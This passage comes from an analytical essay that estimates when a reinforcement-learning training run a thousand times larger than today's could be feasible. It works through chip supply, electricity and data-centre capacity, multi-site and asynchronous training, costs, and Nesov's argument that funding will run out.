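The calculation slightly overstates the need, because designers also used components in 2025 for chips they had not sold by the end of the year. Better chips will also need fewer wafers per H100-equivalent, though perhaps not less memory. Even so, packaging and memory production would have to grow much more than logic production. Packaging enough 2025-type chips for the smaller version of the run would take all of TSMC's packaging capacity for five to seven and a half years, at the rate it should reach by the end of 2026.

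### How fast the world's stock is growing

New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from its Rubin chips by July 2026.

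Chip output can change quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, doubled its TPU shipments between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

If designers sold 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and sell 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. Running all of them for 100 days at 30% utilisation would deliver 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute for the thousandfold run. At 10% utilisation, they would deliver about a tenth. The table assumes the same growth rate continues to 2031 and shows what share of the world's chips the run would take.

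| End of year | World stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share needed at 30% utilisation | Share needed at 10% utilisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 20 | over 100% | over 100% |
| 2026 | 53 | over 100% | over 100% |
| 2027 | 137 | over 100% | over 100% |
| 2028 | 345 | 56% | over 100% |
| 2029 | 870 | 22% | 67% |
| 2030 | 2,200 | 9% | 27% |
| 2031 | 5,400 | 4% | 11% |

The New York Times published a lower projection in July 2026. As quoted in *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*, the newspaper used Epoch AI's figures to forecast a rise from 20 million AI chips "today" to about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million matches Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, which is measured in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Doubling that total every nine months gives 320 million by the end of 2028, close to the table. Most of the difference therefore seems to come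 from treating an old total as current.

The later rows depend on growth that suppliers have not yet promised. TSMC's announced fabs cover production up to about 2028. By 2031, the 2.5-fold rate would require designers to sell almost 250 times as much computing capacity as they did in 2025. If AI chips used up the available wafers around that time, as in the example above, the last row would be too high.

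### Why inference capacity may matter more

Chips are getting better at running models, which is most of the work in RL, faster than their raw speed suggests. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI measured the capacity to run agents with an index of how well each type of chip performs when it runs models, rather than its theoretical peak speed.

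By these figures, each unit of raw speed supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as it had a year earlier. If the design of the model and rollouts stays fixed, this means higher utilisation. A chip that generated rollouts at 10% of its peak speed would reach 18% after one year at this rate and over 30% after two. The thousandfold run would then need about 190 million H100-equivalents instead of 580 million.

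The advantage may not fully carry over to RL, because weight updates and idle time at the end of each step also take up chip-hours. If the gap between the two growth rates comes from utilisation, it cannot last long, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 10% to 30% would be a one-time threefold gain. But that rise directly affects which column of the table applies, and at these rates it could happen well before the world has enough chips for the run.

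### How much of the world's stock one run could use

On the same assumptions, today's largest RL runs need about 190,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 0.4% of the world's stock at the end of 2026. Raising that share would give the largest one-off gain. If a single run used 9% of the stock in 2030, the larger share would increase its compute about 25-fold and growth in the stock would increase it another 40-fold, for a combined increase of about a thousandfold.

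The share depends on how much of the world's compute a developer controls and how much of that it gives to one run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the chips in operation. It calculated this figure from the data-centre power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and the two together had 15 to 20% of the total. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000.

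It is harder to estimate how much compute goes to frontier AI at companies that also use chips for other purposes. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but Google rents much of its capacity to customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute for frontier AI.

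OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as newer figures suggest, their share reaches 80% in about three years, or by the end of 2028.

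After that, leading developers could grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI argues that sustaining fourfold growth would then require annual investment to more than double each year, which it thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. The limit could arrive sooner if four or five developers all expanded at this pace, or later if smaller AI companies and users of other kinds of AI kept more of the supply.

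The second part of the share has much more room to rise. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. If OpenAI's compute continued to quadruple each year, the company had the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s in mid-2026, and Astra used roughly 7% of that. OpenAI could use the rest to serve customers, run experiments or train other models.

If OpenAI kept the run's share of its chips at 7% and its fourfold growth never slowed, it could attempt the thousandfold run in early 2031. By then it would need more than 90% of the world's chips, which its competitors would be unlikely to allow. If it gave half of its chips to the run, it would have enough by late 2029, when it would hold about half of the world's stock. Both dates assume 30% utilisation. A developer that committed half of its chips would give up much revenue and research for 100 days, so it would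 need to expect a large gain from the run.

The chips would also have to work together. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The world's stock is growing more slowly, so the largest sites hold a rising share of it. But the run would still need about 270 sites the size of the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, which has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

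### Lasting growth and one-off gains

The number of chips and their speed, two of the factors that determine a training run's compute, have risen steadily. Epoch AI found in an earlier study that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip must therefore have grown by about the same factor, since 1.6 × 1.6 is roughly 2.5.

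The compute used to train frontier language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, according to Epoch AI. Better and more numerous chips account for only half of that growth rate. The rest presumably came from longer runs, greater use of each system and faster kinds of arithmetic. None of these gains can continue indefinitely.

Lower-precision arithmetic is the clearest example. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, which would cut the thousandfold run's requirement from 190 million H100-equivalents to about 95 million. Moving to 4-bit numbers could double the speed again on chips designed for it. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so precision can't be reduced much further, and training becomes harder to keep stable as precision falls. OpenAI may also have trained Astra with 8-bit numbers, in which case its present speed already includes the first doubling.

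A developer could also halve the number of chips needed by running the training for 200 days instead of 100, but repeatedly doubling the length would delay the model and leave its hardware and methods out of date.

Each of these gains is available only once. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, raising utilisation from 10% to 30% and doubling the run's length would together supply a factor of 12, if developers had used none of them yet. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would bring the thousandfold run forward by 2.7 years. After developers have used up such gains, further growth can come only from more chips and better chips.

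### Years to a thousandfold increase

If compute for the largest RL run grows by a constant factor *g* each year, a thousandfold increase takes log(1,000) / log(*g*) years, so small differences in *g* greatly change the date.

| Yearly growth | What has grown at this rate | Years to a thousandfold increase | Date, counting from late 2026 |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 4-fold | OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | 5.0 | Late 2031 |
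| 3-fold | The world's stock of AI chips in 2025 | 6.3 | Early 2033 |
| 2.5-fold | New capacity sold each year since 2024 | 7.5 | Mid-2034 |
| 1.4-fold | Roughly what better chips alone could provide if spending stopped growing | 20.5 | 2047 |

The fourfold rate probably cannot last for the full five years, because it depends on leading developers taking a larger share of the world's chips. If it lasts until the end of 2028 and growth then falls to 2.5-fold a year, the thousandfold increase will take about six and a half years, until mid-2033. If growth falls to 1.6-fold a year because wafer production limits the supply of AI chips, the increase will take until late 2037. A developer could get there sooner by giving a much larger share of its compute to a single run.

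The 1.4-fold rate is a little optimistic if spending stays flat. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take 26 years. However, the world's stock of computing power would grow faster at first, because each year's new chips add to those already in use. If 33 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2026 and sales rose 30% a year after that, the stock would grow by about 80% in 2027 and 60% in 2028.

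## Data centres, electricity and the length of a training run

The 190 million H100-equivalents in the thousandfold run would draw about 210 gigawatts (GW) of electricity at the efficiency of late 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of that year, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Training Grok 4 used a similar 1.3 kilowatts per H100, based on Epoch AI's estimate that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours and 246 million H100-hours.

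Today's largest RL runs need about 0.2 GW, a quarter of what the city of San Diego uses on average. A load of 210 GW is about 35% of the average load on the US grid, 18% of China's and more than six times Britain's, scaled up from the percentages that Epoch AI (2025) gives for a 30 GW load.

Over 100 days, the run would use about 500 terawatt-hours (TWh), less than 2% of the electricity the world used in 2025. The world's total that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), and the agency expects yearly consumption to rise by 2,100 TWh by 2027. The harder problem is delivering the run's electricity to a few sites at once.

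### Better chips and longer runs

OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year. Each gigawatt therefore supported about 1.33 times as much computing as a year earlier. The table applies that rate to the thousandfold run.

| Efficiency of the chips | 100 days, 30% utilisation | 200 days, 30% utilisation | 100 days, 10% utilisation |
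|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2025 | 210 GW | 105 GW | 650 GW |
| End of 2028 | 90 GW | 45 GW | 270 GW |
| End of 2031 | 38 GW | 19 GW | 115 GW |

Other trends give somewhat different rates of efficiency improvement. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025 while their power doubled each year, so efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.25 a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies an efficiency gain of about 1.4-fold a year. The first entry for 2031 would be about 55 GW at the slower rate or 25 GW at the faster one, instead of 38 GW.

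Running for 200 days instead of 100 halves the power but leaves the total energy unchanged. The last column probably overstates the power, because a chip that is waiting for data draws less than one working at full speed. A developer would still have to build enough power capacity for the times when most of the chips are busy.

### Five years of the world's electricity

Ord wrote that increasing Grok 4's training compute a millionfold would use five years of the world's electricity. A million times Grok 4's 310 GWh is 310,000 TWh, or about 11 years of world consumption at the 2025 level. If RL accounted for half of Grok 4's energy and only that half grew, the total would be 155,000 TWh, or 5.4 years. Ord's figure is about right for RL alone, if chips don't become more efficient.

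The same method makes a thousandfold increase look quite manageable. Multiplying the energy used for the RL half of Grok 4's training by a thousand gives 155 TWh, or two days of world electricity consumption. The thousandfold run would use about six days' worth because it starts from a run with nearly four times as many chip-hours. With the chip efficiency expected in 2031, it would use little more than one day's worth.

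### The largest sites

No existing site comes close to powering the run by itself. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power (power for computing equipment). Colossus 2 has about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. Cooling typically adds another 20 to 40%.

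The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in 2028. Together with the next four largest sites, it would have about 9 GW of IT power, or 11 to 13 GW with cooling. The training run would need 90 GW with the chips available then.

Developers have proposed much larger campuses. OpenAI has leased a campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, that is planned for 10 GW (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, August 2026). SpaceX wants up to 6 GW for a site in Arizona that the county has not yet approved (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center*, 2026). Four 10 GW campuses could power the run if it used 2031 chips.

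The industry as a whole may soon add that much capacity every year. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, counts 60 GW of data centres under construction worldwide. It forecasts that more than 50 GW will open in 2027, about as much as the world had built up to 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 GW, which he calls a hunch. Both forecasts include data centres that do not run AI.

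It is less certain whether one developer could get enough of this capacity. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration, which would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year from 2025. If OpenAI kept up that pace and its chips continued to improve 1.33-fold a year, its whole fleet could carry out the thousandfold run by late 2029, and half of it could by mid-2030. These dates are similar to those from the chip count, but they depend on OpenAI's capacity growing well beyond what it has under construction.

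### What sets the speed of construction

A large data centre can take longer to connect to the grid than to build. The utility first has to check whether its power lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to build more. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for its Arizona campus. In Texas, connection requests exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply, according to EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026). Some developers apply at several places but intend to build at only one, so real demand is lower than the queue implies, but utilities still have to process the applications.

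Many developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with natural gas. At Abilene, the developers planned to start with gas and connect to the grid later (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI data centers*). xAI brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days by installing gas turbines. But buyers of gas equipment also have to wait. In November 2026 Anthropic paid $3.4 billion to take over another company's orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, which suggests it did not want to wait for new ones (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*).

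Data centres powered by gas still need transformers, which reduce the high voltage of power lines to the lower voltages that equipment uses. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, so developers have to reserve them long before the building is ready.

Permits depend on local politics, which have become less favourable. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Arizona's attorney general has asked Cochise County to delay its vote on the SpaceX campus.

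These obstacles delay or stop many projects. Patrizio (2026) reported in July that up to half of the data centre capacity planned for that year could be late, and according to an estimate in EconoTimes, developers may build about 35% of the US capacity they have announced. Ontiveros and colleagues agree that shortages of labour and equipment cause delays, but find that many of the very large sites are on time. They think memory and logic chips may become scarcer than data centres and power in 2027 and 2028.

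In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) also expects that the United States will probably generate enough power. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay for the electricity. He projects that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, close to the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. He also describes a cheaper source of capacity, which is the power that grids have to spare outside the few hottest or coldest days of the year, when demand peaks. If data centres partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the US grid could supply another 76 GW.

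### Whether lead times grow with scale

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that larger projects would slow the growth of compute by taking longer to complete. It estimates that renting a few thousand chips involves almost no delay, while buying tens of thousands takes half a year, building a data centre one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. The lead time grows by about four years as spending rises roughly a thousandfold, from a few hundred million dollars to $300 billion. Epoch AI rounds this to a year for each tenfold increase, though it also uses a figure of eight months when discussing how uncertain the estimate is.

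Longer projects matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. Epoch AI expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait until the resulting models earn money before deciding on the next step, so the delays add up. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to account for these delays.

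Since then, growth has sped up. The 2025 forecast started from OpenAI's compute spending, which had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Brockman later testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Large sites have also stayed on or ahead of schedule. In 2025 the developer Crusoe aimed to have 1.2 GW at Abilene in 2026, two years after construction began. With a 40% allowance for cooling, the 824 MW of IT power there in November comes to about 1.15 GW. Epoch AI now projects that Meta's Hyperion site will be complete in 2028, having earlier expected late 2029 or 2030.

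The delays may have been small so far because investors committed money to the next generation of sites while the current one was still under construction. Epoch AI had recognised that this could weaken its argument. There are some signs of a pause in growth, however. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million should then bring the size of the largest site back to its earlier trend.

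The argument is stronger for the later part of a thousandfold increase, when chip designers would need new factories rather than a larger share of existing ones. If each of the three tenfold steps added a year, an increase that would otherwise take five years would take eight. If each step added four months, the low figure that Epoch AI considers plausible, it would take six years.

### Spreading reinforcement learning over several sites

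In pre-training, chips at every site have to combine their results after each small batch of text. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters in 100,000 steps over 100 days, or one step every 86 seconds. At each step, every site works out how its share of the text should change the weights. These changes take up 2 terabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter. A site needs a connection of nearly 200 gigabits per second to exchange them within 86 seconds, and any delay leaves all the chips idle.

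Rollouts need much less communication. Each site needs a copy of the model, the tasks and the programs that run them, and can then generate rollouts without contacting the others. It sends back the text of each rollout, its score and the probability the model gave to each token, which comes to about 10 megabytes for a rollout of a million tokens. If the central site sends out new weights every five hours at 1 byte per parameter, the average traffic to each site is less than half a gigabit per second.

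The central site still has to update the weights, but it could use much less power than the whole run. If generation takes 90% of the chip time, as it did in some of the earlier experiments, updating takes 10%. With 2031-era chips, that would be about 4 GW out of 38. A site of that size would be larger than any now under construction but smaller than the one SpaceX has proposed in Arizona. Other sites, including older ones and those that serve customers during the day, could generate the rollouts.

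This arrangement would also make it easier to use spare power. A site that generates rollouts can pause when the grid is short of electricity, and the run loses only some of its attempts. By contrast, if one site drops out of a pre-training run that spans several, the others may have to stop.

The company Prime Intellect tried this on a small scale in 2025, when it used RL to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on rollouts from computers that outside contributors ran around the world. Central machines updated the weights and sent new copies to the contributors over ordinary internet connections. The model did only slightly better on mathematics and programming than the one Prime Intellect started from, so the run is evidence that the method works but is little help in predicting how much a large run would improve a model.

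Pre-training can span several sites too. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres, using its own fast network. But Epoch AI says clusters that join several campuses are uncommon, and it knows of none at the scale of today's largest runs. Ostrovsky expects developers to link sites by fibre-optic cable once a training run needs more power than one plant can supply. The largest US plant has a capacity of about 7 GW.

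Using many sites has drawbacks for RL as well. Differences in chips and software between sites could widen the mismatch in token probabilities that lowered the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Every site also holds a full copy of the weights, which gives thieves more places to steal them from.

### The limit of time

More chips allow a developer to make more attempts at once, but they do little to shorten a single attempt. If every update has to wait for tasks that take five hours, a run of 100 days has time for

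2,400 hours / 5 hours = 480 updates.

DeepSeek's R1 run had 10,400 updates. At five hours each, the same number would take almost six years.

An agent that writes 100 tokens per second produces 1.8 million tokens in five hours, so a task of ten million tokens would take more than a day. Some tasks take longer still because the agent has to wait for a program or experiment to finish.

With so few updates, each one would have to use a very large number of rollouts. In the earlier example, with a model of two trillion parameters and rollouts of ten million tokens, the thousandfold run produces about 3 billion rollouts. Spread over 480 updates, that is more than 6 million per update, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Larger batches average out the luck in individual rollouts, but the benefit shrinks as the average becomes more precise. At some point, doubling the batch hardly changes the update,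 so the extra compute achieves very little.

Asynchronous training gets around much of the waiting. Some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights from whichever attempts have finished. If the developer makes an update every half-hour, a five-hour attempt arrives ten updates after it began, but the run has time for 4,800 updates instead of 480. In general,

number of updates = length of the run × permitted age / length of a task,

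where the permitted age is how many updates can take place during one attempt. Khatri and colleagues settled on a limit of eight.

| Length of each task | Updates in 100 days if each waits for the task | Updates in 100 days with a permitted age of eight |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 hours | 480 | 3,840 |
| 1 day | 100 | 800 |
| 1 week | 14 | 114 |

The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by an older version of itself. An old attempt may contain a mistake that the current model no longer makes, or a success from a strategy it has abandoned. Training algorithms partly correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the new and old weights. If the old model chose a token with probability 0.2 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.3, the algorithm multiplies that token's effect on the update by 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

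This correction becomes unstable over long attempts. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole sequence is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few attempts could then dominate the update. Developers therefore usually correct each token separately and cap the ratio, which keeps training stable but makes the correction less accurate. The cap applies more often to older attempts, so the model learns less from them.

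Asynchronous training can also favour short tasks, because short attempts finish first and fill the next batch. A developer can prevent this by reserving part of each batch for long tasks, though attempts at long tasks are the most likely to be out of date.

The experiments that support a limit of eight updates used responses of at most 32,000 tokens, which take minutes to generate. Nobody has published a comparable test with tasks that last for hours. If models can learn from much older attempts, time will matter less than the table suggests. Otherwise, developers will have to train for longer, break long tasks into parts that they can score separately, or make models generate text faster.

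## What a thousandfold run would cost and who could pay

At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, renting the chips for a 100-day thousandfold run would cost about $0.9 trillion at 30% utilisation, or $2.8 trillion at 10%. Building the system would cost several times as much, because chips, buildings and power equipment last for years but must be bought up front. The total research budget would also be larger than the cost of the run, since developers spend most of their research compute on experiments.

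### Renting the chips

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert a run's FLOP into dollars by working out how many chip-hours it needs and multiplying by an hourly price. For the thousandfold run at 30% utilisation, the sum is

5 × 10²⁹ / (10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $930 billion.

By the same method, the largest RL runs of late 2026 cost between $0.9 billion and $2.8 billion.

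Denain and Wu assume hourly prices of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put the thousandfold run at $0.7 to $1.4 trillion at 30% utilisation. Utilisation affects the total more than the hourly price does. They give a utilisation range for RL of 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, the run would cost $5.6 trillion.

Recent prices suggest that $2 per chip-hour is somewhat low. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At the full price, Anthropic is paying more than $2 an hour per H100-equivalent unless the deal covers at least 860,000 of them.

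No one could rent 190 million H100-equivalents today, because the world has less than a third of that number. The price is useful for comparing the run with others and for estimating what it would cost later. If computing power per dollar improves by 40% a year, the cost falls by a factor of about 5.4 in five years. The run would then cost about $170 billion at 30% utilisation and $520 billion at 10%. At the slower historical rate of 30% a year, it would cost about $250 billion and $750 billion respectively.

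| Training run | Cost | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, RL stage | $0.3 million | 140,000 H100-hours at $2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $6 million | Cloud prices |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | 246 million H100-hours at $2 |
| All of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 | $500 million | Estimate by Denain and Wu |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.7–3.5 billion | $2 an hour; the higher figure assumes 10% utilisation for RL |
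| Thousandfold run, late 2031 | $170–520 billion | $2 an hour, less five years of price-performance gains |
| Thousandfold run, late 2026 | $930 billion–2.8 trillion | $2 an hour |

Even at 2031 prices, the run would cost at least 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra and 340 times what OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024. Training tasks would cost extra, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars if people had to write many of them.

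### Building the system

In *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay about how long training compute can keep growing, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $4 million, including its share of the building and other equipment. That is about $55,000 per chip, or $22,000 per H100-equivalent. At this price, a system for the thousandfold run would cost $4.2 trillion at 30% utilisation and $13 trillion at 10%. If compute per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year for five years, these costs would fall to $0.8 trillion and $2.4 trillion.

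Estimates based on power are higher. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. With the chips expected in 2031, the run would need 38 GW at 30% utilisation, which would cost up to $1.9 trillion at that price. The cost in 2031 would probably be between $0.8 trillion and $1.9 trillion, since Huang gave an upper limit.

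Renting one H100-equivalent for 100 days at $2 an hour costs $4,800, a little over a fifth of what it costs to build. The owner would need about 15 months of rent to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity and staff. A developer could therefore justify the cost of the system only if it had profitable work for the chips before and after the run.

### Experiments and customers

Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that developers never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models they released about three months later. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 22.6% of the $141 million the Chinese company MiniMax spent in the year to September 2025, and 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai, also Chinese, spent in the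 year to June 2025.

If the thousandfold run cost $170 billion and took the same share of research compute spending as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, the whole research compute budget would be about $1.8 trillion. At MiniMax's share, it would be about $760 billion. These are shares of money spent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips often sit idle between experiments.

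A developer can make its final run bigger without a bigger budget by cutting back on experiments. Raising the run's share of research compute from 10% to 50% would make it five times larger, equivalent to about 14 months of growth at fourfold a year. But the share can't exceed 100%, so this is a one-time gain of at most a factor of ten.

Cutting experiments also makes the final run riskier, because a method that works in a small run may fail in a $170 billion one. Companies behind the frontier can save on experiments by copying methods that others have already tested, but the evidence that they do so is weak. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, particularly since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. However, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. In any case, a company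 making the first thousandfold run would have no one to copy.

A training run would use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. That is a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that ratio, taking $170 billion of chip time away from customers would cost a developer about $350 billion in revenue.

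Anthropic already has too few chips for its customers. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The share was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. A very large training run would make such shortages worse unless the developer bought more chips for it.

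Better data on how developers divide their compute may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this division regularly. For now, OpenAI's 2024 share is the only estimate for a frontier developer.

### Nesov's argument that funding will run out

Nesov argues that training compute has grown quickly mainly because companies have kept spending more on it, and that they cannot continue to do so beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. His comparison of the systems available to frontier developers at two-year intervals starts with GPT-4, which trained on about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022. In 2024, systems with 100,000 H100s cost $4 to 5 billion to build. For 2026, he expected OpenAI's Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and cost $22 to 28 billion.

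Between the last two systems, the cost rose 2.35-fold a year. If it kept rising that fast, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks no one would pay without much more capable AI. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and that growing by the same factor again at 1.4-fold a year would take another 22 years, until 2050.

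Nesov expects growth to slow just before the thousandfold run becomes possible. His $140 billion system of 2028 could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what the run needs. The $770 billion system of 2030 would cost 5.5 times as much and provide about twice as much computing power per dollar, so it could deliver roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost exactly what the run needs. However, Nesov assumes 40% utilisation, which is high for RL. If spending stopped growing at $140 billion, cheaper chips would take almost seven more years to provide the remaining tenfold increase, and the run would not be possible until 2035.

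### Margins and production

Several commenters on the essay thought Nesov had overestimated the slowdown. One expected competition to shrink Nvidia's profit margins, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60%. Someone who replied accepted 60% as the most buyers could save, but calculated that this would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by only 2.8 years. According to a later comment, Nvidia's margin is only a quarter of a data centre's cost. Removing all of it would be worth less than a year of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

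Google, which helps design its own chips, already avoids much of this margin. Nesov points out that cheaper chips would not change how much money a company can raise, so a developer with $140 billion would buy more chips with it. The savings would make growth before 2029 even faster and the slowdown afterwards more abrupt.

Another commenter estimated compute from the supply of chips rather than from budgets. They calculated that the compute in the largest training runs grew about 3.3-fold a year because chips improved 1.35-fold, production of AI chips grew 1.65-fold and the share of those chips used by the largest runs grew 1.5-fold. They expected that once this share stopped rising, production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chips would improve 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year.

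Nesov then revised his estimate. He noted that the biggest technology companies of 2025 could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much as the largest projects of the dot-com bubble, after adjusting for inflation. AI spending might grow similarly after a slump, by about 1.1-fold a year on average. Combined with 1.4-fold annual gains in price-performance, this would increase the compute a developer could buy by about 1.55-fold a year, almost the same as the commenter's figure. At that rate, a developer that reached Nesov's 2028 system on schedule could attempt the thousandfold run in 2033 instead of 2035.

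The discussion also raised a reason why growth could be slower. Chips improve partly because companies spend more each year on developing them, so if sales level off, price-performance may improve by less than 1.4-fold a year. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse, but said it was unclear how much recent progress had depended on rising sales.

### What companies are spending in late 2026

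Companies' spending is growing much faster than the 2.35-fold a year Nesov assumed. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Neither company has yet had to slow down for lack of money.

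But individual training runs have not kept up with Nesov's trend. At his price per rack, the 100,000 chips used for GPT-6 Astra cost about $5.6 billion, not much more than the systems of 2024 and far below the $22 to 28 billion he expected for 2026. OpenAI has spent its growing budget largely on serving customers, experiments and other models. The 400,000 additional chips Huang mentioned would bring a training system close to Nesov's figure if OpenAI uses them together.

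Epoch AI expects the industry's investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. If utilisation reaches 30%, the system for the thousandfold run would cost about as much in 2031 as the whole industry now invests in one or two years.

But $1 trillion a year already strains the large cloud companies that provide most of it. It takes up most of their operating profits, and even Google plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports. Fourfold growth in leading developers' compute would eventually require investment to more than double every year. If it did so from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $16 trillion in 2031, or about 15% of the world's current output.

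### Can Anthropic and OpenAI afford more?

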